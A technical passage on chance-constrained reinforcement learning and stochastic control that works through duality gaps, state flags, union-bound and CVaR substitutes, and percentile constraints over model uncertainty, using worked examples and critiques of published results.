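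Noise can also replace the coin toss. Suppose the controller in the two-step example starts by reading an irrelevant sensor whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A deterministic policy can take the risky action if the reading is below 0.36 and then repeat its first choice in the second step, which earns 0.72 and closes the gap. Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the reward most when the system supplies little randomness.

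Schmid and colleagues show that a single deterministic policy on the enlarged state is optimal if the lowest cost achievable with mixed policies is a strictly convex function of the required safety. They also point out that some predictive controllers plan a fixed sequence of inputs that ignores the states along the way. Such sequences form an even smaller class of policies, which may have a gap where a class that reacts to the state has none.

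### Policies that fail on purpose

The optimal policy for the two-step example may alarm whoever has to approve it. In 36% of episodes, it breaks the limit by design at the first step, then breaks it again at the second because the episode already counts as bad. With ten steps, it would take all ten risky actions in those episodes. The constraint permits this because it counts bad episodes regardless of how bad they are.

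Larger simulations show the same behaviour. Schmid and colleagues steered a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a forbidden area with probability 0.9. Their policy incurs one penalty when the vehicle first enters the area and then minimises cost alone, so the vehicle drives on through. They also trained a comparison policy with a penalty for every step inside, following Ono and colleagues, which makes the vehicle leave as fast as it can. Both policies were safe in 90% of episodes, but the average cost was 7,260 with the single penalty and 7,580 with the repeated one.

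In a fishery example, the controller maximises the catch over 100 steps and must keep at least 13 units of fish throughout with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. Under the flag policy, the controller fishes hard early on and, if a collapse looks likely, tries to catch whatever remains. This lands 130.1 units, against 121.7 under the policy with repeated penalties, where the controller avoids a collapse until near the end and then deliberately causes one.

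Schmid and colleagues conclude that the formulation suits tasks that restart many times from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters after the first violation. A comfort limit on room temperature might meet the first condition but not the second, since the occupants would still want the room to cool down after it exceeds the limit. If later violations matter too, the designer has to penalize them separately, which changes the problem.

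One way to remove the incentive to fail is to minimise only the cost of trajectories that count towards the safety requirement, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) do in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. They optimise the policy together with a weight between 0 and 1 for each trajectory, which multiplies both the trajectory's cost and its contribution to the required probability. An unsafe trajectory contributes nothing to the requirement, so its best weight is zero and its low cost no longer helps.

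Safe trajectories can also get zero weight, by design, if their cost is too high. If every safe trajectory had to count, the controller could lower its score by crashing whenever an episode's cost became high. At a multiplier λ, the correct rule is to count a safe trajectory if its cost is below λ. The printed derivation gives a threshold of λ(1 − α), where α is the required probability of safety, because it also multiplies the Lagrangian's constant term by the weight. The constrained MDP solved later in the paper has the correct form.

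The tests used a delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6 while using as little drive effort as possible. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gives up at the start and barely moves, so its failed runs use an average effort of between 0.68 and 0.96 in the four test environments, compared with between 9 and 16 for successful runs. Under the new policy, the robot fails only when a risky shortcut goes wrong. In an environment full of round obstacles, the new policy cuts the average effort of successful runs from 9.21 to 7.04, while the average over all runs rises slightly from 5.85 to 5.93. In the simplest environment, the average for successful runs falls only from 16.38 to 16.23.

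The two-step example shows a limit of this remedy. If we rewrite the reward as a cost of 1 for each safe action, every safe episode costs 2, and every policy that stays safe in at least 64% of episodes gets the same score. The always-safe policy is then optimal, but so is the policy that fails on purpose in 36% of episodes.

The paper's main theorem, headed "Strong Duality", proves that the enlarged problem has an optimal policy that needs no further memory, and that this policy solves the original problem. The theorem assumes that the problem has a feasible solution, that the action set is compact and the safe set closed, that costs are continuous and nonnegative, and that transitions are weakly continuous (small changes in state and action change expected outcomes only a little). It does not prove strong duality, which the derivation of the Lagrangian assumes. The missing proof is not hard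 to supply, because the enlarged problem is an expected-cost constrained MDP and so has no duality gap under Slater's condition.

### What the larger state costs

A single flag at most doubles the number of states, and in practice it adds less work than that. After a violation, the best policy ignores the constraint, so it doesn't depend on λ. Schmid and colleagues compute it once and then, for each new λ, solve only for the states where no violation has occurred yet. On their examples this was slightly faster than the method of Ono and colleagues, which has to recompute the policy for every state.

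Keeping a running total takes more computation. Schmid, Miller and colleagues must track the cost so far to decide which trajectories count, so their two-dimensional robot needs a grid of 50 × 50 × 225 cells, or about 560,000 states. Each trial value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds. The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the original state.

Rounding is a further problem. Suppose a budget of 10 must last 100 steps and the controller tracks it in units of 0.01. Rounding every cost up preserves the guarantee, but it can waste up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, a tenth of the budget. Halving the waste takes twice as many budget levels. Rounding to the nearest level wastes less on average, but the recorded total may then be within the limit when the true total is not.

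The position needs rounding too if it is continuous. Schmid, Miller and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety falls below the computed one by at most the product of the number of steps, the volume of the safe set, the diameter of a grid cell, and a constant for how sharply the transition density changes with the state. This bound shrinks in proportion to the cell size, but it can be very loose. For the noise and grid in their experiments, it is in the thousands, and it would have to be below 0.4 to be useful. The evidence that the policies in those experiments are safe enough therefore comes from simulation.

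Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but its reward for safety comes only at the end of a successful episode, so the learner rarely sees it early in training. The researchers therefore trained for safety first, from random starting positions, and adjusted λ only at the end. Training took 91 to 132 minutes. The learned policies were worse than the grid-based ones in three of the four environments. In one, they never found a narrow shortcut, and their cost per successful run was 16.30, compared with 14.31 for the grid-based policy.

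### Continuous time

Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025) prove strong duality without a flag in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*. Their system moves continuously under random disturbances, and the episode ends when it first leaves the safe region or when time runs out. Since no decisions follow a failure, the controller has nothing to remember. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

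1. The disturbances enter through the same channels as the control, and control effort is cheap in the directions where the disturbances are strong. Formally, ΣΣᵀ = κGR⁻¹Gᵀ for some constant κ > 0, where Σ describes how noise moves the system, G how control moves it, and R what control effort costs.
2. Some policy keeps the probability of failure strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition.
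3. The failure probability of the policy that is best for λ changes continuously with λ.

The first assumption makes the best policy for each λ unique. The duality gap is then zero, and the best policy for the optimal multiplier solves the constrained problem without a lottery. This is more than strong duality usually provides. The two-step example violates the third assumption because its failure probability jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 2.

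Patil and colleagues leave the third assumption as a conjecture, but it follows from a formula in their own paper. To estimate the failure probability, they simulate the system without control and give each simulated path a weight that falls exponentially with its cost. The multiplier enters these weights only through a factor e^(−λ/κ) on the paths that fail. If A and B are the average weights of the safe and the failing paths at λ = 0, with each average taken over all simulated paths, the best policy for λ fails with probability

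p(λ) = B e^(−λ/κ) / (A + B e^(−λ/κ)).

This is a continuous function of λ. The odds of failure, p/(1 − p), fall by a factor of about 2.7 each time λ rises by κ.

The result therefore depends mostly on the first assumption. Under it, the control effort equals κ times the relative entropy between the controlled and uncontrolled path distributions, a measure of how far apart they are. This entropy term smooths the problem, as an entropy bonus did for the two-state machine. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the noise is restrictive. It excludes systems in which uncertainty also affects states that the control reaches only indirectly.

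Even when the episode ends at the first failure, the controller still has an incentive to fail, because a failed system stops accumulating costs. In a navigation test, Patil and colleagues found that at a low multiplier (0.05) the best control pushes the robot towards the obstacle or the outer wall from most positions in the safe region. At 0.13, it steers the robot firmly away from the boundary.

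### Constraints without an end date

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (August 2026) extends the flag to systems that must stay safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. If every step carries a risk of at least 1%, no matter what has happened so far, the system will eventually fail with probability 1. The risk per step therefore has to decrease over time, which can happen even with unbounded noise if the noise shrinks as the system settles.

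The method adds three variables to the state. The first is a flag that records whether the episode is still safe. The second equals 1 only at the step of the first violation, so its expected sum over all steps is the probability of ever failing. The third is the current discount γᵗ, which is needed because rewards and running costs shrink over time while a violation counts the same whenever it occurs. At γ = 0.9, a reward at step 22 is worth about a tenth of an immediate one, so the same penalty λ is about ten times as large relative to it.

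The paper proves strong duality over history-dependent randomised policies. It assumes continuous dynamics and running costs, compact sets of safe states and actions, a starting state from which the constraint can be met, and Slater's condition. Slater's condition is printed with the wrong sign, so it requires a policy that meets a looser limit, but the proof needs one that meets a stricter limit. With that correction, the usual argument from lotteries works.

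A further proposition is too strong. It states that dual ascent (dual descent for a problem that minimises a cost) yields a feasible deterministic policy, which the paper also presents as optimal. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of the successive policies converge. In the two-step example, they keep switching between 0 and 1 even as λ converges to its optimal value. The example satisfies the paper's assumptions once we add a discount factor γ and infinitely many further steps at which nothing happens. The only feasible deterministic policy still earns nothing, while a randomised one earns 0.36(1 + γ).

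## What is lost when an easier constraint stands in for the probability?

Adding a flag to the state turns a probability constraint into an expected-cost constraint, but the policy and the learning algorithm then have to handle a larger state. Many designers instead limit a simpler quantity that bounds the probability from above. Common choices are the expected number of unsafe steps and conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. Either limit can guarantee the required probability, but it rules out some policies that meet the original constraint. The duality gap doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the substitute problem with its own dual, not with the original problem.

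### Counting unsafe steps

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of n steps. Whenever an episode has an unsafe step, N is at least 1, so

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

This is the union bound, since E[N] is the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe. Requiring E[N] ≤ δ therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. The new constraint is an ordinary expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, so under Slater's condition it has no duality gap. (In episodes of fixed length, the policy must also know which step it is on.)

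In the two-step example, the reward equals the number of risky actions. Limiting the expected number to 0.36 therefore limits the expected reward to 0.36, whether or not the policy uses memory.

| Constraint | Best reward, two steps | Best reward, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| expected risky actions at most 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| probability at most 0.36, no memory | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| probability at most 0.36, with memory | 0.72 | 3.60 |

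Replacing the probability with an easier constraint loses little when the controller has no memory, but a lot when it does. The best policy with memory puts all its risky actions into the same episodes, and the union bound counts each of those actions separately.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) works out what this substitute guarantees. It requires the probability of being safe, averaged over the n steps, to be at least 1 − δ/n, which is the same as requiring the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], to be at most δ. Some policy is sure to meet this requirement if some policy stays safe throughout the episode with probability 1 − δ/n, which is 99.95% for δ = 5% and 100 steps. This condition is so strict because a failed episode might spend all 100 steps outside the safe set.

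For tasks without an end, they limit the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to γᴷδ. An unsafe step at or before step K adds at least γᴷ to this total, so the probability of any unsafe step up to K is at most δ. The guarantee does not cover steps after K, and a larger K requires a much smaller limit. At γ = 0.95, covering 100 steps requires a limit about 170 times smaller than δ.

*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) uses the same constraint for systems that cannot restart after each trial. It shows that gradients estimated from the system's current state still point in an improving direction if the distribution of states visited from there is similar to the distribution from the original start. The printed threshold is too loose, and the 2019 formula is correct. With γ = 0.95, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, the printed threshold allows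 a discounted total of 0.98 unsafe steps, while the guarantee requires a limit of 0.018.

Paternain and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with probability 0.999. The learned multipliers ranged from 1.128 for a round obstacle that was easy to skirt to 2.835 for a rectangular one near the goal. Using the lowest multiplier for all five obstacles never made the robot safe enough, while using the highest made it safe but reduced its reward. Learning a separate multiplier for each obstacle avoided both problems.

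The learned policy met the required level in 500 test runs and was reportedly safer than required. But 500 runs are too few to confirm 99.9% safety. A policy that hits an obstacle in 0.5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of completing all 500 without a collision.

### A bound on the lost reward

The union bound gives Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], and because N is at most n, Pr(N ≥ 1) ≥ E[N]/n. Every policy that meets the probability constraint therefore has E[N] ≤ nδ, so the optimal value of the original problem lies between those of two expected-cost problems, one with the limit δ and one with the limit nδ.

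Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound. Let w(b) be the best reward when E[N] is at most b, and let λ₁ be the multiplier at b = δ, so that loosening the limit by a small amount gains at most λ₁ per unit. Because w is concave,

w(δ) ≤ primal value ≤ dual value ≤ w(nδ) ≤ w(δ) + λ₁(n − 1)δ,

where the primal and dual values are those of the probability problem. The last term therefore limits two things at once: the reward lost by using the substitute, and the duality gap from using the probability directly.

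In the two-step example, λ₁ is 1 and the bound on the loss is 0.36. Policies with memory lose exactly that much, falling from 0.72 to 0.36. Policies without memory lose only 0.04 and have a duality gap of 0.32.

Chen and colleagues define their multiplier per unit of average safety, which makes it n times λ₁, and write the bound as that multiplier times δ(n − 1)/n. The factor δ(n − 1)/n depends little on the horizon and vanishes as δ shrinks. The bound may behave differently, because the multiplier depends on δ, as they warn, and can also grow with the horizon. In the ten-step version of the example, the multiplier is 10 and the bound is 3.24, which is again exactly what a controller with memory loses.

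A designer who can measure the probability of a violation can set a looser limit on E[N] than the union bound requires. For example, if the controller without memory takes the risky action with probability 0.2 at each step, it has E[N] = 0.4 and at least one violation in 36% of episodes. Loosening the limit on E[N] from 0.36 to 0.4 therefore recovers the full reward of 0.40. In the vehicle simulation of Schmid and colleagues, a penalty per unsafe step tuned in this way gave a cost only about 4% higher than the flag did. The drawback is that no theorem then guarantees safety, so the designer has to rely on the measurements.

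### Training on the probability itself

Designers often choose the expected count because standard algorithms can estimate its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. Chen and colleagues give an equally usable gradient for the probability. Let G be 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Then

gradient of Pr(safe) = E[ G × Σₜ gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The algorithm makes the actions of wholly safe episodes more likely and learns nothing about safety from the others, so it learns slowly if safe episodes are rare. A second version, an actor-critic method, learns an estimate of future outcomes alongside the policy. It replaces G with an estimate of the chance of staying safe from the current step on, so it can also learn about safety from the actions before a failure. It sets this estimate to zero once the episode has failed.

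The second version computes the same flag that closes the duality gap, but only the training algorithm uses it. The policy still depends only on the current state, so the gap remains.

In a simulated moon landing, the lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout with probability 0.95. Without a constraint, 84.3% of landings stayed below that speed. Training on the expected count raised this to 89.0%, and the two versions of the new gradient reached 93.3% and 95.3%. The actor-critic version also earned nearly the same reward as unconstrained training. Any policy that met the union bound's limit would have been safe in at least 95% of landings, so training on the expected count must have missed that limit or aimed at a looser one. The 89.0% result therefore does not show that the substitute constraint permits unsafe policies.

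In a navigation test with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues trained policies with many different fixed weights and compared the rewards of those with similar measured safety. Training on the probability gave higher rewards overall than training on the count. This comparison is more useful to a practitioner than the theorem because it is based on the safety that the count-based policies actually achieve.

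The results on Safety Gym, a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, are harder to interpret. In one task, a simulated car must reach goals among hazards. The new method scored 14.62 in reward and 99.06% in safety, against 7.85 and 89.38% for the count-based method. Each figure comes from ten trained policies with five test episodes each. The safety percentages must measure something other than the share of safe episodes, perhaps the share of safe steps, because shares of 50 episodes would be multiples of 2%. The count-based method's safety results have a spread of 29.81 points, which is what ten results would show if nine were near 99% and one were zero, so a single failed training run could account for the difference in safety.

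### The average of the worst episodes

Suppose an episode's cost Z should exceed 10 in at most 5% of episodes, and consider three policies with the same expected cost.

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Expected cost | Pr(Z > 10) | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 6, equally likely | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 50 with probability 0.10, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0.10 | 50 |
| C | 101 with probability 0.04, otherwise 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 81 |

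A limit of 5 on the expected cost accepts all three. The chance constraint rejects only B. It accepts C because it doesn't measure how far C exceeds the ceiling. A limit of 10 on the CVaR (last column) rejects both B and C.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a formula for CVaR that they credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev. With δ for the fraction of episodes in the tail, it is

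CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / δ }.

The best ν is the value at risk (VaR), the cost at which the worst fraction δ begins.

If CVaR(Z) ≤ d, then the chance constraint Pr(Z > d) ≤ δ holds. If the chance constraint failed, more than a fraction δ of episodes would have Z > d. The worst fraction δ would then all have Z > d, so their average, CVaR(Z), would be above d.

For nonnegative costs, setting ν = 0 shows that CVaR(Z) is at most E[Z]/δ. An expected cost of at most δd therefore guarantees the CVaR limit, which guarantees the chance constraint. The CVaR limit is never stricter than this expected-cost limit, and it can be much less strict. In the table, the expected-cost limit that guarantees the chance constraint is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which would reject even policy A, whose cost never exceeds 6.

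Using CVaR gains nothing in the two-step example, where every unit of cost is a violation. The limit on the CVaR of N has to be below 1 to prevent a policy from taking one risky action in too many episodes. With a limit of 0.99 and δ = 0.36, the best reward is 0.99 × 0.36 ≈ 0.356.

### Why CVaR can have a gap even with memory

CVaR, often described as the convex alternative to a chance constraint, is convex when costs are averaged within each outcome, as when an investor splits money equally between two stocks. A lottery over policies doesn't average costs this way, because each episode incurs the full cost of whichever policy is drawn.

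In the two-step example, "always safe" has a CVaR of 0 and "always risky" has a CVaR of 2. An even lottery between them has a CVaR of 2, not the average of 1, because the worst 36% of its episodes all come from "always risky". In general, the formula expresses CVaR as a minimum of functions that are linear in the trajectory distribution, so the CVaR of a lottery is at least the average of the policies' CVaRs. A lottery between two permitted policies may therefore break the limit.

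This creates a duality gap that remains even when policies can use memory. With the limit at 0.99, the Lagrangian is E[N] + λ(0.99 − CVaR(N)). At λ = 1 its maximum is 0.99, which "always safe" and "always risky" both reach. Any other λ gives a higher maximum, so the dual value is 0.99, while the best permitted policy earns 0.356.

The duality gap disappears if ν is fixed. The constraint then limits the expected value of a function of the total cost, and it becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint once the state includes the running total. In the example, the primal and dual values are both 0.356 when ν = 0. A designer can therefore search over ν in an outer loop and use a multiplier only in the inner problem.

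### Local saddle points

For CVaR constraints, Chow and colleagues instead adjust ν, the policy and λ at the same time. They drop ν for chance constraints. The step sizes shrink at different rates, so ν adapts fastest and λ slowest. They assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed upper bound on episode length, action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. According to their theorems, the policy then converges to a local optimum, meaning that no nearby permitted policy improves on it.

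The argument goes through a local saddle point, a pair (π*, λ*) such that

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ)

for every π near π* and every λ ≥ 0. (With CVaR, ν counts as part of the policy.) If π* broke the constraint, a large enough λ would violate the right-hand inequality, so g(π*) ≥ 0. Setting λ = 0 then shows that λ*g(π*) = 0. For a nearby permitted policy π, it follows that

f(π) ≤ f(π) + λ*g(π) ≤ f(π*).

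The result is local because the algorithm follows gradients on a function with many local maxima and never compares π* with distant policies. The proof does not use strong duality.

A local saddle point may not exist, though, even when some policy satisfies the constraint strictly, and the two-step example without memory has none. Its best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.2 at each step, and the Lagrangian has zero gradient there only at λ = 1.25. At that λ, raising both probabilities by a small ε increases the Lagrangian by 1.25ε², so the policy is not a local maximum, and gradient steps lead away from it. The example meets the listed assumptions, so the convergence theorem for chance constraints needs the further assumption that there is a local saddle point for the algorithm to converge to. Adding the flag to the state creates a local saddle point at λ = 2.

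In the main experiment, a buyer had to decide when to accept a price that doubled or halved at random over at most 20 steps. One version limited the average of the worst 5% of costs to at most 3, while the chance-constrained version allowed at most 5% of costs to reach 3.

| Method | Constraint | Expected cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
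| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All the constrained policies meet their limits, but some have a far higher expected cost than necessary. The policy-gradient method with the CVaR constraint gives an expected cost of 1.997, although the actor-critic method found a policy that meets the same limit at 1.343. The actor-critic policies also take the running total as an input, which may explain part of the difference.

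The two constrained actor-critic rows are more surprising. A CVaR limit is stricter than the matching chance constraint, so the best chance-constrained policy can't have a higher cost than the best CVaR-constrained one. Yet the learned chance-constrained policy has a cost of 1.817, compared with 1.343 for the learned CVaR-constrained policy. A designer who wanted only the chance constraint would have done better to train with the CVaR limit. This is one small problem, but it shows that a constraint that is easier to train with can produce a better policy even when it is stricter.

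Chow and colleagues also attribute the unused room under the limit to local optima. They suggest combining the cautious policy with the unconstrained one until the limit is met exactly, and they justify this by the convexity of CVaR. Picking one of the two policies at random for each episode can achieve this, but the reason is that the resulting CVaR changes continuously with the odds, not that CVaR is convex. For the two policy-gradient policies, the weighted average of their CVaRs meets the limit when the unconstrained policy is used in 41% of episodes. The true CVaR of the mixture is at least that average and may be higher, so the safe share may be smaller.

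### Limiting the risk of single steps

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that earlier work, including that of Chow and colleagues, established no meaningful relation between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian relaxation. This is too harsh, since a local saddle point of the Lagrangian does yield a local optimum of the constrained problem. But they are right about the dual value, which can be far from the primal value, as the two-step example shows.

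Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward of a single step, drawn according to the occupancy measure, rather than to an episode's total reward. For a fixed threshold t, which plays the role of ν, each step's reward r becomes t − max(0, t − r)/β, where β is the fraction in the tail. This gives an ordinary constrained MDP with altered rewards, and the state doesn't need to include a running total. Strong duality holds for each t at which Slater's condition holds. They assume Slater's condition for a range of thresholds around the best one and keep the search over t outside the dual problem, so their relaxation is exact. Standard learning algorithms can solve the inner problem, and the method also covers a broader family of risk measures.

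But their constraint controls a different risk. It depends only on the occupancy measure, so the repeating and independent policies in the two-step example either both satisfy it or both violate it, even though the repeating policy breaks the limit in 36% of episodes and the independent policy in 59%.

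## What if the constraint must hold with a given probability over models?

The chance constraints of the last two sections apply to episodes in a known model. A designer who has only a posterior distribution over models can impose the cost limit in several ways:

- **Averaged constraint.** The expected cost, averaged over the posterior, is within the limit.
- **Percentile constraint.** The expected cost is within the limit in models with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, for example 95%.
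- **Credible-set constraint.** The designer fixes a set of models with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and the expected cost is within the limit in every model of that set.

Suppose the limit is 10, δ is 5%, and the posterior gives 88% to model M₁ and 4% to each of M₂, M₃ and M₄. The designer's credible set contains M₁, M₂ and M₃.

| Policy | Cost in M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ | Average | Probability within limit | Worst in credible set |
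|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 7.92 | 92% | 30 |
| B | 9 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9.84 | 96% | 30 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 60 | 11.04 | 96% | 9 |

Policy A meets only the averaged constraint. Policy B meets the averaged and percentile constraints but not the credible-set constraint, because it exceeds the limit in M₂, which is in the credible set. Policy C meets the percentile and credible-set constraints, but its cost in M₄ raises the average above the limit. Any policy that meets the credible-set constraint also meets the percentile constraint, because the credible set has at least the required probability.

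The three constraints also differ in their duality gaps. The credible-set version is a robust constrained MDP, so the results on worst-case constraints apply to it.

| Constraint | Stationary policies | History-dependent policies, under Slater's condition |
|---|---|---|
| averaged | gap possible | no gap |
| credible set | gap possible | no gap |
| percentile | gap possible | gap possible |

### Averaging over models

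The averaged reward and cost are both linear in the distribution over trajectories, so history-dependent policies, which can reproduce any lottery, have no gap.

Stationary policies can have a large duality gap. Suppose a controller in a single state chooses repeatedly between actions a and b, with discount factor γ = ½. Two models are equally likely. In the first, a keeps the controller in the state and b ends the episode. The second swaps these effects. Playing a gives a reward of 1 if the controller stays and incurs a cost of 1 if the episode ends, while b gives no reward and incurs no cost. The averaged cost must be at most 0.25.

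A stationary policy that plays a with probability x has an averaged reward of x/(2 − x) and an averaged cost of x/(1 + x). The best permitted choice is x = ⅓, which gives an averaged reward of 0.2. The dual value is 0.5, attained at λ = 2, where never playing a and always playing a have the same Lagrangian value. A policy with memory can choose a with probability ½ at the first step and then repeat its choice. Its averaged cost is exactly 0.25 and its averaged reward is 0.5, which equals the dual value, so there is no duality gap when memory is allowed.

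Memory also lets the controller learn which model is true. The current state and posterior are enough for this, so it doesn't need the whole history. Building on *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* by Kim, Kim and Poupart, Lee, Jang and colleagues use this fact in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* to turn the problem into an expected-cost constrained MDP. The posterior in Lee, Jang and colleagues' paper is a product of Dirichlet distributions, fully described by a table of transition counts, and each observed transition adds one to a count. They write a linear program over pairs of states and posteriors and state that its duality gap is zero. The lottery argument applies to this program, but the duality theorem for finite linear programs doesn't, because the program has infinitely many variables.

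To get a finite program, they keep only a sample of posteriors and, after each update, replace the controller's posterior with a sampled one within distance ε. Their bound on the resulting error in the optimal value grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.9, rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, and some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1, the bound is 990ε. No total can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The problem with the averaged constraint has no duality gap over these policies, but solving it can still take a lot of computation.

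### Two equally likely models

The percentile constraint can create a duality gap even in a problem with a single decision. A policy takes a risky action with probability q and earns q in expectation. Its expected cost is q in one model and 3q in the other, and the two models are equally likely. The expected cost must be at most 0.6 with probability at least 0.75 over the models. Meeting the limit in only one model gives a probability of 0.5, so the policy must meet it in both, and the best permitted policy is q = 0.2.

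| Policy | Reward | Probability within limit | Margin | Lagrangian at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| q = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| q = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4 |
| q = 1 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.4 |

If λ is below 0.8, the policy q = 1 has a Lagrangian value above 0.4, and if λ is above 0.8, the policy q = 0.2 has a value above 0.4. The dual value is therefore 0.4, and the gap is 0.2.

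Lotteries over policies don't close the gap, because the problem already allows all of them. An even lottery between q = 0.2 and q = 0.6 is the policy q = 0.4. It would close the gap if it met the limit with probability 0.75, the average of the two policies' probabilities, 1 and 0.5. But its expected costs in the two models are 0.4 and 1.2, so it meets the limit with probability 0.5. A lottery does average the probabilities under a trajectory constraint, because each episode passes or fails separately, but here it averages the costs within each model before the comparison with the limit.

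The designer could instead toss the coin once, deploy the selected policy permanently, and count the coin toss as part of the probability. The lottery then meets the limit with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4, so the gap closes. But half the time the user gets q = 0.6 and knows that this policy has only an even chance of meeting the limit.

Information about the model doesn't close the duality gap either. If the controller learns the true model before deciding, it can take the risky action with probability 0.6 in the low-cost model and 0.2 in the high-cost one, which raises the primal value to 0.4. The dual value also rises, to 0.6, because a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian can now break the limit in only one model.

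### Limiting the percentile directly

The gap in this example comes from measuring the margin as a probability, which jumps from 1 to 0.5 as q passes 0.2. It doesn't come from a non-convex set of permitted policies, because those policies form a single interval, from q = 0 to q = 0.2. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) points out that when the uncertainty has a discrete distribution, the optimal value can jump as the tolerated risk changes. In the example, lowering the required probability from 0.51 to 0.50 raises the best reward from 0.2 to 0.6.

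The designer can express the same requirement as a limit on the 75th percentile of the cost, without changing which policies are permitted. This percentile is 3q, so the margin becomes 0.6 − 3q and the Lagrangian becomes q + λ(0.6 − 3q). At λ = ⅓ the Lagrangian equals 0.2 for every q, so the dual value is 0.2 and the duality gap disappears.

This doesn't always work. Suppose there are 20 equally likely models, and the limit must hold in 95% of them, so at most one may fail. A policy plays action B with probability q and action A otherwise, and earns q. In 18 of the models, neither action costs anything. In model 19, A costs 0 and B costs 10. In model 20, A costs 10 and B costs 4. The expected costs in these two models are 10q and 10 − 6q, and the limit must hold in at least one of them.

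With a limit of 5, "always A" and "always B" are both permitted, but a lottery that picks B with probability 0.7 is not, because it costs 7 in model 19 and 5.8 in model 20. If q is the probability of picking B, the permitted policies form two separate intervals, q ≤ ½ and q ≥ ⅚.

With a limit of 2, the best permitted policy is q = 0.2. The percentile form of the margin is 2 minus the smaller of 10q and 10 − 6q. "Always A" has a Lagrangian value of 2λ, and "always B" has 1 − 2λ. The two values are equal at λ = ¼, where no policy in between scores higher, so the dual value is 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

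For each set of models with enough total probability, the lotteries that stay within the limit in every model of that set form a convex set. A lottery meets the percentile constraint if it belongs to at least one of these convex sets, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex.

A designer with a short list of models can solve a separate problem for each set of models on which the constraint may fail. Each problem has one expected-cost limit per remaining model and one multiplier per limit, so it has no duality gap over history-dependent policies under Slater's condition. The best of these solutions is optimal for the percentile constraint. With 20 equally likely models and a 5% tolerance there are 20 such problems, but with 100 models there are about 75 million. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) therefore uses heuristics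 and mixed-integer programs, which can search over such sets without listing them all, and applies them to disaster relief.

### Tractable cases of percentile optimisation

In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied the percentile criterion, which puts the guarantee on the reward, and found that some versions can be solved efficiently while others are highly intractable. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, general uncertainty about the rewards makes the problem NP-hard even when the transitions are known.

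With known transitions and Gaussian rewards, however, it has an efficient solution. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. If r̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the rewards, the return that a policy with occupancy measure μ achieves with probability 1 − δ is

[μ·r̄ − z √(μᵀΣμ)] / (1 − γ),

where z is the matching normal quantile, about 1.645 for δ = 5%. For δ up to ½ this is a concave function of μ, and maximising it is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem. The same calculation works for a constraint. If the costs are Gaussian, the percentile constraint is

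μ·c̄ + z √(μᵀΣμ) ≤ (1 − γ) d,

where c̄ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of the costs. This constraint is convex, so under Slater's condition it has no gap even over stationary policies.

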